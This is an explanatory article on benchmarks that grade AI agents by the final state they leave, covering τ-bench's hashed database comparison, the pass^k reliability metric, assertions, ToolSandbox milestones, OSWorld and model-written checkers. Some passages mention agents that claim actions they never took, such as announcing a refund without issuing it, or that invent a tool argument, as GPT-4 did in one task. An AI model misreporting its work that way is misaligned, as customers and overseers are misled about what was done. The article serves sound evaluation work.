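# Binary final-state rewards for AI agents and the pass^k reliability metric

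## What does it mean to grade an agent by the state it leaves behind?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as those for searching a flight table, cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, and that chooses for itself which tool to use next. Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. For agents that act on records, a common method is a final-state check. After the attempt ends, a program checks what the agent left behind, usually the contents of a database, and ignores most of the steps that led there. The score is a binary reward of 1 if every required condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an agent that gets two out of three refunds right scores 0.

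An agent can also complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so benchmarks often run every task several times. Some then report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of customer-service conversations that combined final-state checks with pass^k. The paper came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The Greek letter tau stands for "tool-agent-user".

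### One request to an airline

The conference version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) opens with a customer, Mia Li, who has a ticket to Los Angeles but wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. She makes the request by chat, and the airline's agent has to handle it.

The agent has thirteen tools and sees the airline's database only through what they return. Five tools look up information, such as the details of a reservation, and calling one is a read action. Six change records, for instance by cancelling a reservation, and calling one is a write action. The other two are a calculator and a transfer to a human colleague. The database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Its contents are the environment state, meaning everything the agent's actions can change and the grader can read. In a benchmark for office work or programming, the environment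 state might consist of files and settings instead.

The agent receives a domain policy, the written rules it must follow, along with its tools. Two of the airline's rules matter for Mia. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, and it lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it. The booking software enforces neither rule, so if the agent calls the flight-changing tool on a basic economy ticket, the change goes through.

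A second language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments), called the simulated user, writes Mia's messages. It follows hidden instructions that specify her identity, what she wants, a fallback if the airline refuses, and her concise manner. It sees the conversation but none of the agent's tool calls.

In the published example, the agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that Mia bought 21 hours earlier. The agent therefore tells her that it cannot change the flight but can still cancel it and book a new one. She asks it to just cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status in the database to "cancelled". An episode is one such exchange, from the simulated user's first message until it signals that it has finished.

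A trial is one complete attempt at a task, started from a fresh copy of the environment. If a second attempt began with the database the first one left, Mia's reservation would already be cancelled. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which presents a newer benchmark of business workflows, that attempts sharing database rows make both repeated-trial scores and training rewards unreliable. Mia's booking and what she wants stay the same in every trial. Only the wording of the conversation varies, because language models draw their replies partly at random. In the first τ-bench experiments, Yao and colleagues set the agent's randomness to zero and left the simulated user's on, so most of the variation presumably began with the simulated user.

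### Conversation, tool calls, final state

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, separates the transcript of a trial, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can end a transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. To decide whether the agent served Mia properly, a grader could therefore check the agent's messages, its tool calls, or the final state.

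A person or another language model has to read the conversation to judge how the agent handled Mia's request. The reader needs to know the policy well enough to tell that the refusal was right and the offer to cancel was allowed, and has to trust that the cancellation happened.

Grading an agent by its tool calls requires a list of the calls a correct agent would make, which here is a cancellation with the right reservation number. It also requires deciding how to treat calls that aren't on the list. The agent might have looked up the reservation twice, or searched for flights to San Francisco before Mia gave up on the idea. Neither does any harm, but a strict comparison with the list would count both as errors.

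A final-state grader compares the database as the agent left it with a ground-truth state, the end state marked as correct in the benchmark. Suppose that for this task the ground-truth state is the original database with Mia's reservation cancelled and every other record unchanged. The grader can then ignore the phrasing, the order of the lookups and the number of messages. It will still catch an agent that broke the rules and moved her to the San Francisco flight, or one that promised a cancellation and never made it. It will also catch side effects, which are changes to the environment state that the task did not call for, such as a travel certificate issued as an apology.

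Older benchmarks for tool use mostly graded the tool calls. Li and colleagues point out that such tests can show whether a model picked a suitable tool and gave it validly formatted arguments, but not whether it completed the task. For example, a correctly formatted cancellation call may contain another customer's reservation number.

Yao and colleagues grade the final state because this replaces "subjective and noisy human judgments" with a mechanical comparison. They acknowledge that it shifts the labour to the people who write the tasks, because comparison with a single ground-truth state is fair only if the customer's instructions and the policy together allow exactly one acceptable outcome. If the instructions for a purchase do not say which card the customer wants to use, the simulated user may name one card in the first trial and another in the second, and two equally good agents will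 leave different databases. So the team wrote each set of instructions, ran an agent on it, read what happened and revised the wording, repeating the process until they found no remaining ambiguity. For the retail half of the benchmark, they ran every task more than 40 times with one model and inspected all the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded.

Grading only the final state misses some of what the agent did. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, but a database in which Mia's reservation is cancelled looks the same whether or not she agreed. Answering a question doesn't change the database either, so τ-bench adds a simple test of whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed.

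A single test can combine all three. Anthropic's guide sketches one for an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A language model grades the conversation for empathy and clear explanation. A check on the tool calls requires that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A state check requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The test also sets a limit of ten turns. Such a test covers more of what a business wants, but it brings back a judge that can give different verdicts on the same conversation and that someone must calibrate against human graders.

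### From unit tests to customer service

The practice of grading language models by results, rather than by resemblance to a model answer, came from programming. Researchers had commonly scored generated code by its textual overlap with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on Codex, that many different programs do the same thing, so overlap with one of them is poor evidence of correctness. They found that programs that did not work often had higher overlap scores than programs that did.

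HumanEval grades programs with unit tests, short checks that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. It has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. A final-state check on a database works in much the same way. Both methods accept any route to a correct result, and both fail the whole attempt if a single condition isn't met.

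The Codex team also adopted a measure called pass@k ("pass at k") from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues (2019). It is the chance that at least one of k independent trials of the same task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and produced at least one working program for 70.2 percent when given 100 attempts per problem.

Final-state checks were used for other kinds of software before they were used for customer service. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, checks whether an order actually exists instead of relying on the confirmation page. OSWorld, which covers whole desktop computers, inspects files, application settings and databases after the agent has finished. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench* announcement, WebArena and its contemporaries had no customer, so the agent received all its information at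 the start and then worked alone. A service agent has to get the facts from a customer over many messages. τ-bench put the final-state check at the end of such a conversation in two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and the airline with 50.

τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent trials of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. With one trial, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same. GPT-4o, the best model in the first τ-bench experiments, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 on those tasks was below 25 percent.

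People sometimes confuse pass^k with the success rate. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the sequel to τ-bench, describes pass^k in passing as the fraction of k independent runs that succeed. By that definition, an agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each task would score 50 percent at any k, but its true pass^8 is about 0.4 percent.

### Why a programmer can live with one success and an airline cannot

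Pass@k is the natural measure for a programmer who can ask a model for a hundred versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. The other ninety-nine waste only some computing time.

Most of the benefit of drawing many samples came from having tests to check them, though. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance and picks the best of k samples. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample, and 77.5 percent when the tests could select among 100. When the team instead picked the one of the 100 to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure was 44.5 percent.

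A customer-service agent is in a worse position still. It has no tests to run, because nobody has written down the correct end state for a real customer's request, and its actions take effect immediately, so a mistaken cancellation cancels someone's trip. Yao and colleagues rule out methods in which an agent tries, reflects on its failure and tries again, because they say a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer. The company, however, receives the same request many times. In its announcement, Sierra refers to consistency "across millions of interactions". At that volume, an agent that handles a request correctly four times out of five will fail many customers, even though it is capable of handling the request correctly.

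Sierra explains a pass^8 of 25 percent as a 25 percent chance of resolving all eight cases of the same issue with different customers. This explanation is helpful but slightly generous, because real customers with the same issue would differ in more than their phrasing. In the eight trials, the customer has the same name, order and intentions, and only the wording of the messages changes.

### The benchmark since 2024

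Sierra has released a successor roughly once a year. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added technical support for a telephone company. Its simulated user also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent suggests it, so the environment state now includes things that only the customer can change. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the existing tasks and added a banking domain and a version with live speech. In the banking domain, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to find the rules and some of its tools in a collection of 698 documents. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) presents the speech version.

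In September 2026, Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* announcement called reliable customer service by a model "table stakes", a bold claim given that the best agent in the banking experiments six months earlier had completed about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. The new benchmark, described in *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), is harder. It gives a coding agent a company's scattered records and a simulated client to question, and has it build the customer-service agent itself. The best system tested, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9 percent of the trials, against 82.2 percent for a reference agent built by experts. The grading has hardly changed since 2024. The finished agent talks to simulated customers that weren't available while it was being built, and it passes a task when the final database and the information it gave the customer match the results marked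 as correct.

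## How is the final state compared with the ground truth?

Each τ-bench task comes with an answer key that neither the agent nor the simulated user can see. It lists the write actions a correct agent would take, with their exact arguments, and any facts the agent has to tell the customer. If the policy forbids everything the customer asks for, the list of write actions is empty. The grader uses the list to build a correct database and compares it with the agent's final database, rather than matching the agent's tool calls against the list.

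### From a fresh database to a score

The program that Sierra published with the benchmark works in five steps:

1. It loads a fresh copy of the shop's or the airline's database.
2. The agent and the simulated user hold their conversation, and the agent's write actions change that copy.
3. When the episode ends, the program reduces the changed database to a short fingerprint.
4. It loads another fresh copy and runs the write actions from the answer key on it, through the same tools that the agent used. The result is the ground-truth state. The program takes the fingerprint of this database as well and checks whether the two fingerprints are equal.
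5. It searches the agent's messages for each fact in the answer key.

The fingerprint is a hash, the output of a function (here SHA-256) that turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. If the two hashes are equal, then for all practical purposes every record in one database matches its counterpart in the other. This includes the records of the hundreds of customers unrelated to the request, so the check also catches side effects.

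Running the answer key through the tools produces the ground-truth state, so no one has to write out what a correctly changed reservation looks like, with its new flights, payments and refunds. A bug in a tool usually affects both databases in the same way, so it does little harm to the comparison. But a wrong argument in the answer key produces a wrong ground-truth state, and the procedure has no way to detect the error.

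Yao and colleagues write the reward as

r = r_action × r_output, with r ∈ {0, 1}.

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 if they differ anywhere. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string or if the task requires none. Their product is 1 only when both are 1, so the mean reward over many tasks is the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. If the reward were the average of the two factors, an agent that quoted the right refund but never issued it would get half a point, and a benchmark score of 50 percent could mean either that the agent had completed half of the tasks or that it had half-completed all of them. Pass^k also requires a binary reward, because it counts successful trials.

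### Mei Davis and the water bottle

The τ-bench paper illustrates the formula with Mei Davis, a customer of the online shop. The simulated user's hidden instructions say that she wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. She should make both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the savings for both. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

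All three items belong to one delivered order, and the shop's software accepts either a return or an exchange for it, but not both. Once the agent requests one, the order no longer counts as delivered, and the tool for the other no longer works. The agent therefore has to calculate both amounts before requesting either. Returning the bottle brings a refund of $54.04, and exchanging the other two items saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

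The answer key contains one write action, a call to the tool for returning delivered items. Its arguments are the order number, a list containing the bottle's item number, and the credit card that receives the refund. When the program runs this call on a fresh database, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the tool records the item and the card. The key also contains two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", which must appear somewhere in the agent's messages.

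Here is how some possible conversations would score:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both sums in one message, then returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up the order three times, offers sympathy, quotes the sums in separate messages, then returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes both sums, then enters the pet bed's item number in the return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
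| Quotes both sums, then makes the exchange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both sums, announces the return, but never calls the tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle and says that the exchange would have saved "about $42" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent could also find Mei's account either by her e-mail address or by her name and postcode without affecting the score.

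In the third row, the agent understood the request, did the arithmetic correctly and chose the right tool, but entered one ten-digit number wrongly. The tool accepts the call because the pet bed is part of the order, so the final database shows a return request for an item that Mei meant to keep. The hashes differ, and the agent receives a reward of 0, the same as an agent that ignored her request.

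The string search is cruder than the database comparison. It ignores case and removes commas from the messages, so a thousands separator doesn't prevent a match. But it doesn't check what a number refers to, so an agent that mixed up the two savings would pass.

### One acceptable ending

The method depends on the precision of Mei's instructions. If they didn't state her preference for the larger saving, an agent could correctly finish with either a return or an exchange, depending on which the simulated user chose in that run. If they left out the word "cheapest", the saving from an exchange would depend on which pet bed and which chair she picked, and no fixed string could represent it.

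The instructions, the policy and the data must together allow only one acceptable outcome. For example, the shop allows a refund to the original means of payment or to a gift card that the customer already has. If a customer paid by credit card and has no gift card, the refund can only go to the credit card. If she also had a gift card, the same instructions would allow two different final databases.

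Yao and colleagues looked for violations through the repeated trial runs and rewording described earlier. This works because an ambiguous task tends to fail often, and reading a few failed conversations shows whether the agent or the wording was at fault. But it would tend to miss two kinds of ambiguity. The first is ambiguity that rarely affects the outcome. If a loose phrase leads one conversation in twenty to a different but acceptable ending, the task still has a success rate of about 95 percent, and anyone who inspects only low-scoring tasks will miss it. The second is ambiguity that a particular model always resolves as the annotator did, which would be found only by testing a model that resolves it differently.

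Li and colleagues, from Microsoft and four universities, required each task in their benchmark of 507 business workflows, which runs on a system called ThinkingBox, to have a unique correct outcome. Reviewers examined every task and revised or dropped it if the policy supported conflicting outcomes. The team also limited how much the simulated user can improvise, since an invented order number could lead a careful agent to the wrong record. The opening request is identical in every trial. In later messages, the simulated user may use only the facts in its brief and the conversation so far, must copy names, dates and numbers exactly, and must answer "I don't know" when it has no relevant information. The simulated user is a language model and may still break these instructions, but they narrow the range of conversations that a task can produce.

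Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark excludes workflows with several defensible resolutions, which are common in ordinary office work. For example, an angry hotel guest might reasonably get a refund, a better room or a voucher. A benchmark with one ground-truth state per task must either omit this case or include a policy that determines which one she gets. Graders that test selected properties of the final state, instead of all of it, can accept more than one outcome.

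### Making two correct databases look the same

An exact comparison counts every difference, including those the agent didn't cause. If the shop's software gave each return a random reference number, the agent's database and the ground-truth database would contain different numbers, and every agent would score 0 on every return. The tools therefore have to be deterministic, meaning the same call on the same state always leaves the same records.

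τ-bench achieves this by fixing values that real software would generate. The first reservation that an agent makes in a trial always gets the code HATHAT, the second HATHAU and the third HATHAV. Each new reservation carries the same creation time, 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024, which is also the current time according to the airline's policy. A frozen clock keeps the policy's answers stable as well. Mia Li's ticket, for example, is 21 hours old in every trial. On a real clock, her 24-hour right to cancel it would have run out three hours after the authors wrote the task.

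Order can also cause accidental differences, because reversing a list changes its hash. Before hashing, the program sorts the fields within each record by name but leaves lists as they are. The shop's tools therefore sort the item numbers before storing a return or an exchange, so an agent can name a kettle and a lamp in either order. Reservation codes are not handled this way. If an agent books two trips in the opposite order from the answer key, each trip gets the other's code, and the agent scores 0 even though it did the job properly.

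Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of leftover randomness in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, music and payment apps. They reran the recorded code, unchanged, from 71 archived runs in which an agent had failed its task. No language model was involved, so only the software could vary. They first set the seed, the starting number that determines what a random-number generator produces, once at the beginning of each run. Only 42 of the 71 replays matched the archive in printed output, database changes and verdict. When they reset the generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

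Most of that gap came from the text on the screen, such as the expiry times of login tokens. Based on the database changes and the verdict alone, 66 replays matched with the single seed and 70 with the repeated resets. In the four runs that made up the difference, Liu and Lu sorted and hashed the rows of every table and confirmed that the contents differed, including the fields for password-reset codes. The verdict was still the same in every replay that finished, because AppWorld's grader tests particular requirements. A grader that hashed the whole database would have treated those four pairs of final states as different.

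Liu and Lu isolated the cause in a further experiment. They took two replays of one run, checked that their tables matched row for row, and added the same call to each, a request to send a password-reset code to a given address. Both replays returned the same response, but their rows then differed because the random-number generators had reached different points and produced different codes. Giving both generators the same seed just before the call removed the difference. Either code would have worked for a customer who had forgotten her password, but an exact comparison would have accepted only one. A benchmark has to generate such values predictably or leave them out of the comparison.

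### A really fresh start

Reloading the database doesn't reset information that software keeps in memory. AppWorld, for example, keeps its list of cancelled login tokens outside the database. In one archived run, the agent logged in 20 times. Replaying the run produced 20 different tokens under one method and the same token every time under the other. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. When the tokens were different, the first still worked and the program added a row for a playlist. When they were all the same, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the software refused the request and added no row. If such a list carried over between trials, an agent could fail because of what another agent did in an earlier trial.

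For this reason, Li and colleagues start an isolated session of all the tools for each attempt, which shares no database rows or stored tool results with any other. They also tested that every task returns to the same starting state after a run. Isolation matters even more because benchmarks often run many trials at once to save time.

Hashes are useful for testing the reset itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a different agent benchmark, restored each one five times and compared the SHA-256 hashes of the copies. All 144 checks passed. To find out whether the test could fail, they made 45 small alterations across 15 of the saved states, such as raising a counter or dropping the last message, and the hashes exposed all of them. They also note that the test can't detect state missing from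 the snapshot. If a snapshot leaves out something like AppWorld's list of cancelled tokens, the hashes of the copies will still match.

Grading can also interfere with retrieving the agent's final state. In ten of the AppWorld runs, running the grading code in the same process changed which database the program treated as current. Exporting the agent's results after grading then produced the wrong files, although the agent's own database was intact. Liu and Lu recommend saving an unalterable copy of the final state before grading begins. τ-bench avoids the problem by hashing the agent's database before it loads the copy for the answer key.

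### Any number of checks

ThinkingBox generalises the τ-bench formula. Li and colleagues define the verdict V on an attempt as the product of all the checks for the task:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m, with each c_i ∈ {0, 1}.

Here m is the number of checks. Each check may use the final state, the list of changes between the starting state and the final state, and the record of the conversation and tool calls. Mei Davis's task fits this form with m = 3, since it has one check that the databases are equal and one check for each of the two strings.

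Comparing the databases is the only kind of check in 477 of the 507 tasks. In the other 30, a language model also judges whether the agent's final message meets yes-or-no requirements, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification. Li and colleagues add these requirements only where the database can't show whether the agent did the job.

A hash shows that two databases differ but not where they differ, and ThinkingBox's consulting domain alone has 30 tables across 18 business systems. The program therefore compares the hashes first and, if they differ, goes through the records and reports each field that is wrong, missing or extra.

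Li and colleagues collected these reports for 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. The hashes differed in 99 percent of the trials. In 78 percent, at least one field held a wrong value. In 43 percent, the database contained an extra record, such as a duplicate ticket, and in 25 percent something was missing. A single trial could fall into all of these categories. The extra records are a good reason to compare whole databases, because a grader that looked only for the expected changes would have missed them.

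The field reports don't affect the score and are mainly useful to the people who maintain the tasks. When several capable models fail a task by producing the same value in the same field, the answer key is the first thing to check.

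## How else can a correct final state be specified?

The main alternative to τ-bench's exact match is an assertion, a short test of one property of the final state. Suppose someone asks a phone agent to text Jane that they will be there, and the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to turn the service on, find Jane's number and send the message. An exact match would require the phone to end up identical to a correctly changed copy, whereas an assertion might check that the message database contains a text to Jane's number with roughly the right content.

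The two methods treat unlisted changes in opposite ways. An exact match rejects all of them, harmless or not, while an assertion ignores whatever it doesn't mention. A designer can also combine the two by writing an assertion about the message, listing the parts of the phone that may change, and requiring everything else to stay as it was. Suppose that list allows one new message to Jane and a change to the cellular setting:

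| How the agent leaves the phone | Exact match | Assertion about the message | Assertion plus list of allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service on, message sent in the expected words | pass | pass | pass |
| Service on, message sent in slightly different words | fail | pass | pass |
| Message sent, service switched off again | fail | pass | pass |
| Message sent, Jane's older messages deleted | fail | pass | fail |
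| Message sent, with a copy to Jane's boss | fail | pass | fail |
| Service on, message typed but never sent | fail | fail | fail |

The exact match is too strict about the wording and the cellular setting, and the bare assertion misses the deleted messages and the copy to the boss. The combined check gets every case right, but only because its author remembered to list turning on cellular service as an allowed change. Without that entry, it would fail an agent that did the task correctly.

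### Assertions at a telephone helpdesk

Barres and colleagues grade the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench with assertions alone. Assertions suit troubleshooting because a good agent may have the customer change a setting on the simulated phone, only to find that the setting wasn't the cause. If the setting stayed changed, an exact match would fail the agent.

The team built its tasks from small problems, each defined by three kinds of function:

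- Initialization functions create the problem, for example by putting the phone in airplane mode.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that fix it, here the customer's tool for switching airplane mode off.
- Assertion functions test whether the final state is acceptable, for example whether the phone's service status is "connected".

A generator combines these problems into tasks. The problems are sorted into 15 groups, and those in the same group exclude one another. The generator picks at most one problem from each group and joins their functions together, which produces 2,285 tasks. The benchmark uses 114 of them, chosen to balance three complaints (no service, no mobile data and failed picture messages) and the number of problems per task, which ranges from two to nine. The longest solutions take 12 actions.

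The generator can test each task before any agent attempts it. It runs the initialization functions, then the solution functions, and checks that every assertion holds. It also checks that the task remains unsolved until all the solution functions have run. Suppose a task combines airplane mode with disabled roaming for a customer abroad. If the assertions already held once airplane mode was off, an agent could ignore the roaming problem and still pass, so the task would fail the second check.

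Sierra says the generator removes the laborious work of writing scenarios by hand, and the paper describes its tasks as provably correct. They are provably correct only in the sense that the tests show each task has a solution and that an incomplete version of this solution doesn't pass. The tests don't show that every final state satisfying the assertions is acceptable. For example, an agent that fixed a signal problem and also enabled roaming on a line that didn't need it would pass unless an assertion checked roaming.

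In the airline and retail domains, τ²-bench still compares databases. Its software lets task writers choose among several criteria for each task, including the database comparison, assertions, required facts in the agent's messages and required tool calls.

### Several right answers, but no collateral damage

AppWorld uses the combined approach. Trivedi and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tests meant to accept different ways of completing a task while catching unexpected changes, which they call collateral damage. *ProST* (2025), a study of small models trained on the benchmark, reports that it has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios, set in nine simulated apps for shopping, music, payments, e-mail and similar purposes. A typical solution is about 50 lines of code that make nearly ten calls to the apps. After the code finishes, hand-written assertions check the final database, and all must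 pass.

Correct solutions with code of that length can differ in many small ways. If the user wants a playlist of ten particular songs, for instance, the order may not matter, so an assertion should compare the songs as a set. The same test suite can also fail an agent that bought an album the user didn't ask for.

Whoever writes a task has to decide which differences are acceptable. If the list of allowed changes is too short, the check fails agents that took a valid route the writer didn't foresee. If it is too long, the check can miss damage.

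### Checks before the end

A final state doesn't show when each change happened or which changes the agent undid. Two benchmarks also check the state during the episode.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil et al., 2025), checks for an exact state match after each turn of its multi-turn tasks. The user's messages are fixed in advance. After the agent handles each one, the grader compares the simulated systems, such as a file system, with the state that a reference list of calls would have produced by that point. It also checks that the agent obtained the results of any necessary lookups, because a read action leaves no trace in the state. The agent must pass both checks at every turn. According to *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), version 4 of the leaderboard has 800 such tasks over eight sets of tools. They include ordinary requests,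 requests that lack a necessary detail, requests that need a missing tool, and very long inputs.

Checking the state after each turn is stricter than checking it once at the end. An agent that puts a file in the wrong folder after the second message and moves it to the right one after the third reaches the correct final state but fails the task. Checking each turn also requires the user's messages to be fixed in advance. A simulated user who improvises may mention the folder in the second message of one trial and the fourth message of another, so no reference state could be assigned to a particular turn.

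Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, solved this problem by attaching the requirements to events instead of turns. The software saves a snapshot of every database at each turn. The authors of a task then define milestones, events that must happen at some point, and minefields, events that must never happen. For a text message with the cellular service off, there are four milestones:

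1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database then contains a text to exactly the right number, with content that loosely matches what the user wanted.

Each milestone has a similarity measure between 0 and 1. The program looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that respects the required order and gives the highest average similarity, written score_M+. It calculates score_M− for the minefields in the same way. The final score is

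score = score_M+ × 𝟙(score_M− = 0),

where 𝟙 equals 1 if no minefield event occurred and 0 otherwise. In one minefield task, the user's question depends on the current time, but the agent has no tool for finding it. Any call to the tool that subtracts one time from another must therefore contain an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored 0.

Milestones allow more trial and error than BFCL's checks do. The agent can try to send the message, get an error, switch on the service and try again without losing points. But a milestone can require a step that some good solutions don't need. If an agent already had Jane's number and skipped the contact search, it would score at most 0.75 even though Jane received the right message. Minefields penalize only the events that someone thought to forbid, so other side effects don't lower the score, and Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for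 impossible tasks.

The score is also not binary, so *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* follows an earlier study in counting any score above 0.55 as a success. An agent can miss one of four milestones entirely and still exceed this threshold. Success rates calculated this way aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that requires every condition to be met.

### Inspecting real software

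τ-bench and AppWorld use databases built for the benchmarks, so their designers know where every piece of information is stored. Ordinary software is much harder to check because programs write timestamps, caches and logs as they run. Two correct attempts rarely leave identical disks, so requiring an exact match over a whole computer would fail nearly every correct attempt. Benchmarks for desktops and phones therefore extract and test a few relevant items.

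*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of functions to check each desktop task. A getter extracts the relevant part of the final state, such as a spreadsheet, a settings file or the browser's cookies, and an evaluator tests it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter reads the cookie store and the evaluator checks that Amazon's cookies are gone. Without a further check, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass.

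Some tasks require the program to save a file or reopen an application before the getter can retrieve this information, and the team had to use reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information in Thunderbird, an e-mail program. *OS-MAP* (2025), a later desktop benchmark, also describes substantial reverse engineering. About 8 percent of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, for instance because they ask for a feature that the application lacks. No final state can show that an agent recognised this, so the agent has to declare the task infeasible to earn the point.

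The original 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions. Writing and examining the check for one task took a graduate student about two hours, and two authors who hadn't written the task then attempted it. Some faults remained, and in July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 issues, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and fragile evaluation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, notes that the release updated most of the instructions and evaluation functions, and that another 10 percent of the instructions have changed since. It says the value of comparing scores from different dates is uncertain.

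The successor, *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, each task has many weighted checkpoints, which yield two scores. One is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied, and the other counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. Only the second corresponds to a binary reward. *OS-Omni* (2026), whose workflows cross several platforms, likewise inspects documents, application databases and external storage after the agent finishes.

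*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 116 types of phone task in 20 apps, with names, dates and other details filled in at random for each run. Assertions work well here because the same function can take the random details as arguments. For example, `event_exists(event)` looks for a calendar entry with the chosen title, time and length, and `message_exists(phone_number, message)` looks for a text in the messaging database. For apps that use a common type of database, the checks test whether the agent added or deleted the right rows. Where the stored data is hard to reach, as with a timer that is set but not started, the grader reads the screen. Some tasks combine two jobs, such as writing a note and texting its contents, and award half a point for each.

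Randomly chosen details may combine to make a task impossible or trivial. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld's setup procedures reduce this risk, but that no automated test checks all the combinations in advance. The τ²-bench generator can test its tasks because each one has a solution that a program can run.

The best agent in the AndroidWorld paper completed 30.6 percent of the tasks, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a system that completed 100 percent. As agents approach the maximum, errors in the checks account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents another phone agent, reports that AndroidWorld's fixed assertions can reject a valid alternative workflow.

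### Checkers written by models

In MCPMark, a benchmark where agents work on files, databases and web services, each task and its checker took several hours of expert work. Two projects in 2026 tried using language models for this work.

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn short hints such as "Meal Planner with Fridge Scan" into complete tasks for a personal assistant, each with a prompt, a starting environment, a ground-truth state and a program to verify the result. A separate checking agent scored each draft and sent weak ones back for repair, which took 2.67 rounds on average. As part of the scoring, it rebuilt the environment twice and compared snapshots. The snapshots recorded only the titles of notes and the names of reminders, so the comparison would have missed a difference in the text of a note. An accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one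 to two hours to build.

After the automated checking and repair, three people audited the 46 candidate tasks and excluded 6, or about one in eight. Some of these exclusions may not reflect grading problems, because the audit also covered realism and clarity. Reviewers can also read a verification program without noticing what it omits. Measuring false passes and false fails requires running the program on final states whose correct verdict is already known.

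*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements on MCPMark's 30 file-system tasks, using the benchmark's hand-written checkers as the reference. For each task, Claude read the instruction and the starting files, then invented correct and incorrect final states. It wrote a checker and revised it until the checker sorted those states well enough. The finished checkers agreed with the hand-written ones on all 141 invented states. This was an easy test, because Claude had written both the finished checkers and the states.

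The team then compared the model-written checkers with the hand-written ones on 122 distinct final states that agents had produced while attempting the tasks. The two agreed on 113. The model-written checkers passed 44 states, of which 3 were false passes, and wrongly failed 6 of the 47 states that the hand-written checkers accepted. The errors depended on the agent. For the weaker one, GLM-5.2, 3 of 21 passes were false. For Claude, none of the 30 passes were false, but the checkers rejected 5 of its 35 correct states. A checker's error rate on one agent therefore does not reliably predict its error rate on another. These rates might differ in ordinary use, because the team had kept only the state that the checker ranked highest in each round.

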